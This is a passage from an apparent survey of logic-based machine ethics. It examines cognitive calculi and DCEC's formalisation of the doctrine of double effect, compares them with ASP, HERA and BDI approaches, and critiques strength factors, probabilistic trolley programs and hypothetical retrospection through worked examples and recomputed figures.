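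The slip would change the verdict on the push case. The printed line would keep the formulas about the man who falls in front of the trolley but delete those about the trolley and the people it threatens. The prover could not derive that anybody else dies, so the man's death would not count as a means, and the doctrine would permit the push. In the published result, pushing fails this clause, so the program presumably used the intended definition.

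### The two trolley simulations

In the simulations, the trolley threatens two people instead of five. P1 and P2 are at positions 4 and 5 on the main track. In the switch case, P3 is at position 3 on the side track. In the push case, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of the main track. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

With these utilities, the only good effect an action can have is to end a death. Nobody is dead when the agent acts, so "end" must include "prevent". Over a horizon of ten moments, preventing two deaths contributes +20 and P3's death contributes −10, so the switch has a net utility of 10 and passes F2. Killing one person to save one other would score 0 and fail. If "end" did not include "prevent", the switch would score −10.

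The background knowledge includes the statement that the agent ought to save P1 and P2, and rule 4 turns this into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human participants to save the people on the track.

The event calculus first simulates what happens with and without the action:

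| Case | Formulas | Time without the action | Time with the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s |

ShadowProver then took 0.57 seconds to verify F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together. Checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. The switch passes every clause, and the push fails only F4. If we delete P3 from the switch case, the trolley still turns off the main track and the two people live, but in the push case that leaves nobody to push and the two people die.

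Pushing passes F3b because nothing in the background knowledge implies that the agent intends P3's death. But many defenders of double effect would say that anyone who stops a trolley with a person's body intends the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state that their formalisation includes Kamm's doctrine of triple effect. Dropping F4 is the obvious way to obtain that doctrine, but this would permit the push, which triple effect forbids.

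### Deleting a person to test a harm

In the HERA model of the push case, the push was permissible if the modeler wrote that pushing, and not the man's death, saves the others. Deleting the whole person instead of only the death avoids this dependence on the modeler's choice, because deleting the man also deletes the push.

However, the test can delete too much. Suppose a drug cures a patient but first makes her nauseous for an hour. The nausea involves the patient, so the test removes every formula that mentions her. The cure then no longer follows from the remaining formulas, so the nausea counts as a means to it and F4 forbids the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. Their example is a bat hitting a window, but in medicine the side effects and the benefit usually affect the same person.

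The test fails in the opposite way when the person harmed is the source of the danger. For example, a robot might kill an infectious patient to protect the rest of a ward. If we delete the patient, the infection disappears and everybody else stays healthy, so the killing counts as a side effect. If enough other lives were at stake and the robot intended only to protect them, only a prohibition under F1 could stop the robot.

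### What the other agent has to reveal

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to check systems that do not use logic internally. In their example, two driverless cars must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Double effect permits the first car's action and forbids the second's, even though the cars have the same utilities, options and behaviour.

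It follows that nobody can verify compliance with the doctrine by looking only at a system's inputs and outputs. One could ask the system what it intends, but would then be relying on its honesty. At the other extreme, an inspector might have access to everything the system believes and intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set a minimum between these extremes, the grey-box requirement. At any time, an inspector must be able to establish:

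1. what the system intends and does not intend;
2. which actions its ethical code prohibits.

They argue that intentions cannot always be worked out from utilities. For example, winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is.

They sketch how two common kinds of system could meet the requirement. One is a planner that describes each action by its preconditions and the facts it adds or deletes. The planner's goal provides its intentions, and a ranking of actions from forbidden to obligatory provides the prohibitions. In this sketch, a fact counts as a means to a later one if some action in the plan has the first fact as a precondition and a later action adds the second.

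This definition does not require a causal link between the two actions. If a hospital robot annoys a visitor, apologises and then delivers blood, the definition counts the visitor's annoyance as a means to delivering the blood, because the annoyance is a precondition of the apology. The definition also misses the push case as Lindner and his co-authors model it, because their plan contains only one action.

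The other kind of system is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of an agent that acts on incomplete information to maximise a reward. It has no separate goals from which to infer intentions, and it treats each state as a whole, so it doesn't separate good effects from bad ones. An existing POMDP would therefore need changes before anyone could check it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest splitting states into variables with their own utilities and giving the agent explicit goal states as well as a reward.

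Bringsjord and colleagues extend the requirement to people in their proposal for guns that lock themselves. An AI guarding a gun would have to know what the person holding it intends and whether the action is permissible. In one simulation, ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the AI must lock an attacker's gun. In another, it took three seconds to prove that the AI must not lock the gun of a police officer who shoots the attacker to save four colleagues.

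The proofs rely on a rule against preventing other people from achieving their goals, unless double effect overrides it. In one passage the rule protects only innocent people, but the version used in the simulations covers any human. Under that version, the AI would need the override even to lock the attacker's gun, since this prevents him from achieving his goal.

### The counterfactual clause

The 2017 formalisation and the 2021 simulations both leave out the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe it as requiring that the action be unavoidable.

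The omission matters because F1 to F4 never compare an action with its alternatives. Suppose the bystander could also stop the trolley with an emergency brake, without hurting anyone. Turning the switch would still satisfy all the clauses, but a condition that the action be unavoidable would rule it out.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define the test as a whole outside the language of DCEC because it refers to what the background knowledge can prove. As a result, an engineer can find out that double effect permits an action, but an agent cannot yet reason that another agent knows this. The researchers planned to add the test to a later version of the calculus.

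### Self-sacrifice, weakness of will and virtue

Some extensions of DCEC attach strength factors to beliefs. Bringsjord and colleagues use such factors to let one agent decide between conflicting reports.

Another extension covers self-sacrifice. If a bystander jumps in front of the trolley to save the others, his death is a means to saving them, so ordinary double effect forbids the jump. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a version that allows harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm affects only itself. The agent must recognise that it is the one harmed. A robot that knows unit 7 will be destroyed, but doesn't realise that it is unit 7, is not knowingly sacrificing itself. The calculus therefore needs a special way to express beliefs about oneself.

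Akrasia, or weakness of will, means acting against one's judgement of what one ought to do. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, present an eight-part definition based on Augustine. In outline, the agent believes that it ought to do one thing, desires to do another, and knows that it cannot do both. The desire overrides the belief, the agent does what it desires, and it later believes that it should have done the first thing instead.

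This definition fits badly with the rules the lecture gives alongside it. Under those rules, an agent that recognises a real duty intends to fulfil it, and whatever an agent intends to do happens. An agent could therefore be akratic only about a duty it wrongly believed it had. Representing ordinary weakness of will would require dropping or weakening one of the rules.

The extension to virtue ethics begins with admiration. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, formalise a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people learn what virtue is by identifying those they admire and studying them. The main definitions are:

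- An agent *admires* another's action if it is pleased and believes that the action had positive total utility.
- Somebody is an *exemplar* for an agent who has admired them at least *n* times.
- A *trait* is a type of action that somebody performs in at least *m* situations, together with a generalisation of those situations.
- A *virtuous person* is an exemplar for at least *n* agents.
- A *virtue* is a trait that at least *n* virtuous people have.

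The learner adopts the traits of its exemplars. For example, if an exemplar is honest with both Jack and Jill, the learner generalises to being honest with everyone. The printed formula for a virtue omits the word "virtuous", so any trait that *n* agents share counts as a virtue, even a bad one.

In the simulation, a market seller truthfully reports that one item is new and another is old. An observer that already regards the seller as an exemplar learns the trait of saying what one believes when doing so has positive utility. The observer then answers truthfully about an item of its own. ShadowProver took 3.6 seconds. The learned trait is weaker than honesty, because it gives a seller no reason to mention a defect when doing so would cause more harm than good.

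## How the other approaches compare with cognitive calculi

The group at Rensselaer that developed cognitive calculi has also argued that rival approaches are too weak for ethics. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues listed seven requirements for a program that solves ethical problems involving several agents. The program must:

1. withdraw conclusions when new information undermines them;
2. resolve inconsistencies when appropriate, and otherwise tolerate them and carry on reasoning;
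3. use more values than "true", "false" and "unknown", in particular probabilities and strength factors, which grade how well supported a belief is;
4. base its answers on arguments made up of explicit steps;
5. take every step by a stated inference rule that a machine can check, even if the step is an analogy and not a deduction;
6. reason about what people and machines know, believe, desire, perceive, communicate and feel;
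7. attempt problems that no program can solve in every case, such as whether a given formula is provable.

Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024), in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, repeat the list with small changes. For example, they add intention to the sixth requirement and no longer mention emotion.

The developers of cognitive calculi wrote these criteria, so they predictably favour cognitive calculi. The criteria do not require a program to finish in time, work out causes correctly or reach verdicts that people would accept on reflection. The last criterion on the list excludes every reasoner confined to a decidable logic, although whether ethics needs an undecidable one is disputed. The developers' own systems have not always met the criteria either. The 2017 version of double effect could not handle uncertainty, and the simplified calculus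 they ran in 2021 had operators for belief and common knowledge but none for desire, perception or intention.

### Their verdicts on rival systems

In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues praised Ganascia for seeing that a machine must handle conflicting ethical positions, and for turning to BDI logics. But they find that BDI logics cover few mental states and have no operators for communication or emotion. DCEC has an operator for communication, but its standard version has none for emotion.

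They find Cointe and his co-authors' approach interesting, but object that it does not cover detailed formalisation of ethical principles or arguments between agents about them. The point about arguments is correct, because Robin Hood can judge Little John by Little John's own principles, but the two cannot debate which principles are better. They object to Lorini's DL-MA mainly because it is propositional and relies on possible worlds.

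Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recognised two existing implementations of double effect, one by Berreby and her co-authors and the other by Pereira and Saptawijaya. They called the second "truly excellent" as propositional modelling, but objected that both are extensional and that double effect needs quantifiers over utilities.

The objection about quantifiers is weak for the cases Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran. Their trolley simulation adds up the utilities of a few deaths over a limited number of moments, which a logic program can also do. Quantifiers would matter more for proving that an agent complies with double effect in every action it ever takes, a requirement they describe as a stronger version of the doctrine. But their version of DCEC cannot express compliance in every *situation*, because that would require quantifying over formulas.

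### Do extensional systems contradict themselves?

The claim that extensional systems produce contradictions when representing mental states rests on the proof about the detective, who knows that the killer owns the knife but does not know that Moe is the killer. The proof requires a knowledge predicate with names inside it and the equation "Moe = owner(knife)". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add that more careful encodings of knowledge in first-order logic also lead to contradictions, as they had argued in 2012.

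Berreby et al.'s 2015 trolley program contains no statements about knowledge, belief or intention, so this contradiction cannot arise. Its weakness is that it ignores motives.

HERA treats intention as a label. It lists `five_saved` as an intended consequence, and this symbol has no names inside it to swap. Even labels that do contain names are safe in ASP:

```
knows(detective, killer(owner(knife))).
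-knows(detective, killer(moe)).
owns(moe, knife).
```

A solver finds no contradiction here, because ASP treats `moe` and `owner(knife)` as different objects. But if the detective learns that Moe owns the knife, the program will not infer that she knows who the killer is unless someone writes a rule for this.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a similar convention in their own test for harm as a means. Its simpler version assumes that every object has at most one name, which rules out the equation in the knife proof. They give a more complicated version for cases where the assumption fails.

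Modal logics with possible worlds also avoid the contradiction. LogiKEy can define such logics inside higher-order logic, which is itself extensional. If R *w v* means that world *v* is compatible with what the detective knows in world *w*, the three premises become:

```
1. ∀v. R w v → Killer v (owner v)    she knows the owner is the killer
2. ¬ ∀v. R w v → Killer v Moe        she does not know Moe is the killer
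3. Moe = owner w                     Moe owns the knife in world w
```

Line 3 is about the owner in the actual world *w*, but line 1 is about the owner in each world *v*, so the swap is not allowed. All three lines are true if, in some other world compatible with her knowledge, Ann owns the knife and is the killer.

Other researchers use the same idea. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (2022) covers such translations. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses modal logics over "cognitive worlds" to represent different points of view without such faulty substitutions. Nested knowledge can also be represented. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) cites an Isabelle/HOL automation of the wise men puzzle, in which each man has to reason about what the others know.

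Bringsjord and his co-authors also object to possible worlds on philosophical grounds. In their view, knowing something requires believing it on the strength of a proof or argument, and possible-worlds logics do not define knowledge this way. But none of the rules they give for DCEC requires an agent to have such an argument, and one of them infers knowledge directly from perception. In DCEC, as in possible-worlds logics, agents also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which is a well-known flaw. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi*, a page by the Rensselaer group, suggests a similar rule for knowledge.

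The charge of contradiction therefore applies to systems that treat "knows" as an ordinary first-order predicate, but not to most of the other approaches. A fairer criticism is that many of these approaches leave out mental states or support few inferences about them.

### The approaches side by side

In this table, nested beliefs are beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and "always stops" refers to the search for an answer.

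| Approach | Nested beliefs | Quantifiers | Source of meaning | Always stops | Checkable result | Implementation | Largest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horty's STIT logic | No | No | Possible outcomes | Yes, with the newer algorithm | Proof or counter-model | Athena | Hospital with two robots, simplified |
| LogiKEy | Yes, if defined | Yes | Possible worlds, for most logics | No | Proof or counter-model | Isabelle/HOL | Gewirth's moral argument |
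| Logic programs | No | Over finite lists | Answer sets or similar | Yes, for finite programs | Justification tree in some solvers | ASP solvers, QUALM | Three treatments, 100 patients each |
| HERA and planning | No | Over finite lists | Equations or changes of state | Yes | Reasons for the verdict | Software library, planners | Small dilemmas |
| BDI agents | Limited | Over finite lists | Rules for running the program | Yes, for finite models | Check of every run | Ethan and AJPF | Aircraft, 54 states |
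| Cognitive calculi | Yes, to any depth | Yes | Inference rules | No | Proof | ShadowProver | Trolley case, 39 formulas |

Cognitive calculi and LogiKEy are the only approaches that combine nested beliefs with full quantifiers, and proof search is not guaranteed to finish in either. All the cases are small, and they differ too much to show which system would handle a larger one best.

### The price of expressive power

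Propositional logic is decidable because a program can settle any question by trying every combination of true and false. First-order logic is only semi-decidable because a systematic search will find a proof if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. Second-order logic, which also quantifies over properties, is not even semi-decidable.

In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues argued that human reasoning needs this much expressive power. In their example, a dog trainer called David knows that some properties are scary and that any dog with one of them is scary. He perceives that Rover has long incisors and prominent muscles, which are scary properties. ShadowProver, working with a third-order version of DCEC, proves that Rover is scary. But most of the example fits into one line of ASP:

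```
scary_dog(D) :- has(D, P), scary_property(P).
```

This line leaves out what David knows, but it shows that one can treat properties as a list of objects. Third-order logic is useful here only for claims that go beyond any such list.

Bringsjord and his co-authors note that ASP aims to balance expressive power, ease of use and efficient computation, and say they do not want this balance. Instead, they give ShadowProver a time limit and accept that it will sometimes fail to answer. They report that their three case studies finished well within the limit.

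Time limits are risky for double effect because two of its clauses require that something *cannot* be proved. Suppose the prover runs out of time while looking for a proof that an action is forbidden. If the agent concludes that the action is not forbidden, it may do something its ethical code prohibits. It would be safer to report the time-out separately and ask a person.

They also appeal to Gödel's speedup theorem, which implies that some statements have far shorter proofs in a higher-order logic than in a lower one. Restricting a logic can therefore make some problems harder. But a short proof may still be hard to find, and the theorem does not show that ethical problems benefit from higher-order logic. It is also uncertain how much computation the alternatives require, since *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* describes the complexity of deontic logic as relatively unexplored.

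### What is lost without a semantics

The inference rules of a cognitive calculus alone define its operators, so the rules can't be checked for soundness and completeness against a separate semantics. DCEC, for example, has a rule that agents perceive the actions they intend. If DCEC had a separate semantics, one could refute this rule by describing a robot that intends to deliver a dose but drops it. Because the rule is instead part of what "intends" means in DCEC, the example shows only that the operator differs from the ordinary word.

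The philosopher Arthur Prior illustrated a more general danger in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". It has two rules:

```
from p         infer p tonk q
from p tonk q  infer q
```

Together, these rules let you derive any *q* from any *p*. Philosophers who explain meaning by rules often reply that a statement containing a connective must not let you infer more than you needed to introduce the connective. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow any new operator with "appropriate" rules, so which operators they allow depends on what counts as appropriate.

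Counter-models also help to explain failed searches, whereas ShadowProver's published algorithm just reports that it found no proof.

An implementation can still be sound and complete relative to the rules. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) describes its ASP implementation of causation as sound and complete in a similar sense. For the corresponding proofs about ShadowProver, Bringsjord and his co-authors (2024) refer readers to the 2019 paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues, which does not contain them.

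### Five tests of harm as a means

Each approach has its own way of deciding whether a harm is a means to a good effect:

- Berreby and her co-authors look for a harmful event in the chain that prevents another harm or produces a good.
- QUALM removes the harm and checks whether the agent's goal still follows.
- HERA makes the harm false in its equations and checks whether any good effect becomes false.
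- Lindner and his co-authors delete the harm from the effects of a plan's actions and check whether the plan still reaches its goal.
- DCEC deletes every formula about the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether any good effect changes.

Four of the earlier cases bring out the differences:

- Ward: a robot kills an infectious patient to protect the other patients.
- Body: the agent pushes the man in front of the trolley, and the model records his death separately from the position of his body, which stops the trolley.
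- Brake: the push stops the trolley, but an automatic brake would have stopped it if it had still been moving.
- Transplant: a bystander turns the switch to save five people, and surgeons later use the dead man's organs to save a stranger.

Applying the tests by hand gives these results:

| Test | Ward | Body | Brake | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby's trolley program | Means | Means | Means | Means |
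| QUALM | Means | Depends on the query | Side effect | Side effect |
| HERA | Means | Side effect | Side effect | Means |
| Lindner's planning test | Means | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |
| DCEC | Side effect | Means | Side effect | Means |

In the body case, QUALM classifies the harm as a means if the query removes the collision, but as a side effect if the query removes only the death.

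Most supporters of double effect would probably call the death a means in the first three cases and a side effect in the transplant case. None of the tests gives all four of these answers, and every test based on what would have happened without the harm fails in the brake case.

The trolley program goes wrong only in the transplant case, where it counts a benefit the bystander did not intend. If its rule covered only the goals the agent intended, it would give the expected answer in all four cases. DCEC's intention operator could supply those goals, so the two approaches might work better together than alone.

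### Perception, emotion and hand-written knowledge

An obvious objection to cognitive calculi is that they start reasoning only after perception is complete. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues accepted that their example assumed human-level perception in robots, and that this was close to science fiction. They replied that they were contributing the reasoning and hoped others would combine it with advances in perception.

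This is a reasonable division of labour, but DCEC makes it harder than necessary. In DCEC, whatever an agent perceives is true, so an engineer cannot describe a robot as perceiving something that isn't there. The 2024 paper improves on this by inferring only a graded belief from perception. It also calls the neglect of perception a gap in logic-based AI, and presents case studies with the robot PERI.2 and with ARCADIA, a program that models human attention and perception.

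Other critics say that ethics depends on emotion. Bringsjord and his co-authors agree that emotions matter and that artificial agents do not have them, but argue that logic can capture the structure of emotions. This answers part of the objection, because a care robot could infer that a threat will frighten a patient without feeling fear itself. But people often notice that something is wrong because they feel sympathy, and a robot without sympathy needs another way to notice it before it can start reasoning.

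They give a similar reply about consciousness, accepting that agents without it may be "zombies". They aim to model precise, rational thought, not how people ordinarily think. This suits a robot's own decisions better than its judgements about people. If a robot assumes that a tired nurse believes everything that follows from her beliefs, it may conclude that she knowingly gave the wrong dose when she had only failed to connect two facts.

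The last objection is that people have to write the system's knowledge by hand. Bringsjord and his co-authors plan to connect their reasoners to existing databases of concepts and facts. They also suggest that a reasoner could generate new knowledge from what it perceives, which they call "learning ex nihilo". Both methods could supply facts, such as which drugs are dangerous together, but they leave open where the ethical premises would come from, since deduction cannot yield a duty unless the premises already imply one.

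### Independent evidence

No independent group appears to have benchmarked cognitive calculi on ethical problems. In their 2025 survey, Zhong and colleagues describe DCEC alongside other logic-based systems but do not include it among their examples of evaluated systems. They also note that machine ethics has no standard way of measuring performance, so other approaches share this problem. Grandi and colleagues, in a short overview of logics for ethical reasoning, mention work based on ASP, epistemic logic, BDI agents and higher-order logic, but not cognitive calculi.

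The Rensselaer group has published run times for its own examples. In the 2021 study, ShadowProver took 2.87 to 3.82 seconds to reason about each of four reports from other agents. That may be fast enough for a decision about a building, but it is too slow for a car that is about to hit someone.

In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote that direct comparison with other modal provers was impossible because no similar system existed for DCEC. They planned to isolate simpler fragments for benchmarks. Researchers could test a fragment with only belief operators on QMLTP, an existing library of problems in first-order modal logic, wherever the fragment's rules match those of a standard logic.

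## Reasoning when facts, outcomes or moral theories are uncertain

Most of the cases so far stipulate who is on the track and what each action will do. A working robot rarely knows this much. A care robot with a dose to deliver may be unsure about four different things:

- *The present state*: has the patient already had the dose?
- *Outcomes*: will the drug cause a bad reaction?
- *Other minds*: when she refused it yesterday, did she mean it, or was she confused?
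- *Moral theory*: should her refusal count for more than her health?

Checking the chart may answer the first question. The second can't be answered until the robot acts, and talking to her may help with the third. No measurement can answer the last question, which involves moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory or value is right.

### A harm that is only probable

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 formalisation of double effect does not account for uncertainty, because its utility sum counts every effect of an action in full, however improbable.

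Suppose a drug is sure to relieve a patient's pain, worth +10, but may cause a fatal reaction, worth −100. An engineer has to either list the death as an effect or leave it out. With the threshold of 0.5 from the trolley simulations, the results are:

| Chance of death | Death listed | Death left out | Death weighted by its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −90, forbidden | +10, permitted | +9, permitted |
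| 20% | −90, forbidden | +10, permitted | −10, forbidden |

Neither of the yes-or-no versions distinguishes a small risk from a large one. The first would rule out most of medicine, and the second would permit the drug even if it killed half the patients.

Weighting the sum repairs only the utility clause. It is less obvious what probability does to the condition against using harm as a means.

### Decision rules and a probabilistic logic program

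*Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012) combines two existing systems. One uses abduction to generate the possible decisions, then ranks them by their consequences. The other, P-log, adds probabilities to answer set programming.

In their version of the switch case, the five people on the main track can help each other escape. Each has a 60% chance of getting help. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help still dies with probability 0.4:

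```
a given person dies:   0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4  =  0.64
all five die:          0.64 ^ 5         =  0.107
```

The program multiplies the chance that all five die by five, which gives 0.54. This is less than the one certain death from turning the switch, so it recommends watching. If people with help die with probability 0.6 instead, the chance that all five die rises to 0.254 and the product rises to 1.27, so the program recommends turning the switch.

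The first recommendation is wrong on the program's own figures, because the rule counts only the outcome in which all five die and treats four deaths the same as none. The expected number of deaths from watching is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, and the chance that at least two die is 94%. Even if help always worked, two people would die on average, so comparing expected deaths would always favor turning the switch.

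Their second case has a similar problem. Ian can shove a man off a bridge in the hope that he lands near a switch, survives and diverts the trolley onto an empty track. With the main settings, shoving has an expected utility of −0.76 and watching −0.84, so the program recommends shoving. But the program leaves out some of the outcomes in which the shoved man dies. Including them all lowers the figure for shoving to −1.13, which reverses the recommendation. If we also count the expected deaths among the five, and not only the case where all of them die, shoving again has the higher expected utility, at −2.54 compared with −3.5 for watching. The probabilities are the same in all three calculations, so the recommendation depends on which outcomes the programmer lists.

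Expected utility also does not capture the distinction that double effect was meant to draw. Han and colleagues still classify the shove as impermissible under double effect. Under triple effect they classify it as permissible, because Ian hopes the man will survive. They argue that uncertainty does not excuse using someone as a means. A person who diverts a trolley towards a man so that his body will slow it intends to use him, even if he may get out of the way.

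The last example concerns another person's mind. A man has fallen from the bridge and died, and a jury has to decide whether Ian, who was there, shoved him on purpose. The probability of this depends on whether Ian was running and whether the bridge was slippery:

| | Not slippery | Slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Not running | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Running | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The program returns a guilty verdict if the probability is above 0.95 and a not-guilty verdict if it is below 0.6. If the jury knows only that the bridge was not slippery, the probability is about 0.8 and the program returns no verdict, which Han and colleagues interpret as a need for more evidence. A criminal court that could not get more evidence would have to acquit.

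### Uncertain values in HERA

HERA, the library that checks several ethical principles against causal equations, can also represent uncertainty about what people value. Lindner and colleagues give a robot several causal agency models with different utilities, and a probability for each model. In their example, taken from Stuart Armstrong, the robot can bake a cake or kill three people and does not know which of these actions people would like. The robot starts with four equally likely models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees people praise or condemn something. Praise has a probability of 0.8 if the thing is good and 0.2 if it is not, and these probabilities are reversed for condemnation.

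| Cakes | Deaths | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Good | Bad | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Bad | Good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Good | Good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The program calculates how sure the robot should be that an action is permissible by adding up the probabilities of the models in which a given principle permits it. At the end, the probabilities under the utilitarian principle are 0.80 for baking and 0.20 for killing. Under the Pareto principle, they are 0.96 and 0.36. The praise for the cake does not affect the utilitarian figures, because baking is better than killing whenever deaths are bad, whether or not cakes are good.

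These figures do not reflect how much is at stake. Two actions might each be 80% likely to be permissible, even though a mistake would annoy the patient in one case and kill her in the other. The robot also gets a separate figure for each principle and has no way to combine them, so this method handles uncertainty about values but not about which principle is right.

### Strength factors

In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) added degrees of belief to a small cognitive calculus that has operators only for belief and perception. They adapted a scale by Roderick Chisholm because they wanted something easier for users to understand than raw probabilities. In the table, withholding judgement means believing neither a statement nor its negation.

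| Grade | Name | An agent believes φ at this grade if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | withholding judgement is not more reasonable than believing φ |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgement |
| 4 | Evident | φ has grade 3, and the agent is certain of anything more reasonable to believe |
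| 5 | Certain | φ has grade 3, and nothing is more reasonable to believe |

(The printed formula for grade 4 says "some statement" where it needs "every statement", which would make grades 3 and 4 identical.)

Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined, and a program needs a definition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give one in three parts:

1. If both statements have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable.
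2. If at least one has no probability but the agent can prove both, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable. Cost could mean the length of the proof, for example.
3. If at least one has no probability and the agent cannot prove both, the more reasonable one is the one that would take the smaller change to the agent's knowledge to prove.

The third part is useful for statements such as "Jack believes that Mary is at home", which rarely come with a probability. In one example, a detective knows that the owner of a gun committed a murder, that the killer is Alice or Bob, and that Alice owned the gun some time earlier. The detective can prove that Alice did it by assuming only that she kept the gun, while proving that Bob did it requires a more complicated assumption, such as a sale. There is therefore some presumption that Alice is guilty. If the detective is certain that the gun did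 not change hands, Alice's guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

The three parts can conflict. Suppose a robot gives probability 0.9 to "the patient is asleep" and 0.6 to "the ward is busy", but has no probability for "the nurse is worried". It can prove none of these statements. To prove the one about the ward, it would need a small change to its knowledge, with a medium change for the nurse and a large one for the patient. The statement about the patient is then more reasonable than the one about the ward, because it is more probable. But the statement about the ward is more reasonable than the one about the nurse, and the one about the nurse is more reasonable than the one about the patient, because each needs a smaller change. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the relation to be transitive, but their definition does not guarantee this.

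When an agent draws a conclusion from several beliefs, the conclusion takes the grade of the weakest one. By default, the agent can combine beliefs only if their grades differ by at most two. These rules are simple to compute, but they don't account for how doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent premises and each is 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. Whatever an agent perceives gets grade 5, so this version has the same problem with faulty sensors as DCEC.

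### The lottery paradox

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test the system on a lottery with a trillion tickets, exactly one of which will win. An agent that knows this believes that some ticket will win. It also seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, since its chance of winning is one in a trillion. But if the agent combines its beliefs about the individual tickets, it concludes that no ticket will win.

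Their solution is to give the two beliefs different grades. The agent is certain (grade 5) that some ticket will win. Each ticket is more likely to lose than win, so the belief that it will lose has grade 2, as does the conclusion that none will win. Because the grades are three apart, the agent cannot combine the two contradictory beliefs to derive any conclusion whatsoever.

This solution is inconsistent with the rest of the system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prove that a belief at one grade also holds at every lower grade, so the agent believes at grade 2 that some ticket will win. It also believes at grade 2 that none will win. By the definition of grade 2, each belief is then more reasonable than the other, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own conditions on the relation rule out.

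The limit on combining grades suggests a better answer. To infer "no ticket will win" from "each of these tickets will lose", the agent needs the premise that these are all the tickets. That premise has grade 5 and the beliefs about the tickets have grade 2, so the limit should keep the agent from combining them and reaching the absurd conclusion. This would work only if the system stopped agents from downgrading a belief they are certain of in order to combine it with a weak one.

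### Withholding belief

The system also includes a consistency condition, which applies to every grade *p*:

```
Γ ⊢ B^p(a, t, φ)    if and only if    Γ ⊬ B^p(a, t, ¬φ)
```

One half of the condition sensibly requires that if the background knowledge proves that an agent believes φ, it does not also prove that the agent believes ¬φ at the same grade. The other half requires a proof that the agent believes φ whenever there is no proof that it believes ¬φ. Before the toss of a fair coin, the agent would then have to believe in heads or believe in tails. Since the condition also applies to grade 5, the agent would have to be certain of one of them. It could not withhold judgement, although the definitions of grades 1 and 3 depend on that option.

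Replacing "if and only if" with "only if" removes this problem, and the proof that higher grades imply lower ones needs only that direction. A smaller problem is that the proof also assumes that believing a statement and believing its negation are never equally reasonable. With a fair coin, the two are equally probable, so neither belief is more reasonable.

### Can grades replace probabilities in double effect?

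Strength factors would be more useful for ethics if an agent could include them in the utility sum for double effect. For the painkiller, the agent would need to weigh the relief against the risk of a fatal reaction. If it grades beliefs only by comparing probabilities, its belief that the patient will not have a fatal reaction gets grade 2 whether the chance of death is 1% or 40%. The expected utility is +9 at 1% and −30 at 40%, so the belief has the same grade when the agent should give the drug as when it should not.

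A higher probability does not raise the grade by itself, because grade 3 requires comparing the belief with withholding judgement, which has no probability. Even the belief that a one-in-a-trillion ticket will lose stays at grade 2. The scale only ranks beliefs, so any numbers a designer assigned to the grades would be arbitrary.

An agent could instead use grades as a filter and ignore a harm if it is beyond reasonable doubt that it will not happen. But a standard strict enough for ignoring a possible headache may be too lax for ignoring a possible death. If the agent has probabilities, it can use them in the sum without first converting them to grades.

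### Judging an action in hindsight

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks expected utility is the wrong tool. Suppose you can have an apple, or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. The toss is clearly better, and you can see this without working out how many apples a holiday is worth. Rules do not handle risk well either. If an action is wrong whenever it *might* break a rule, hardly anything is permissible. Someone could set a limit on the acceptable probability, but the limit is hard to justify, and if it rises with the benefits, the theory becomes an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

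Hansson's alternative is *hypothetical retrospection*. You imagine each possible outcome and ask whether, looking back, the decision was a mistake given what you knew at the time. If you take the apple, you will have missed a good chance of something far better, but if you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend the choice.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. Each possible outcome of an action provides an argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of a second action attacks this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

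1. Did the first outcome violate a moral principle that the second did not?
2. Was the first action more likely to violate that principle than the second?

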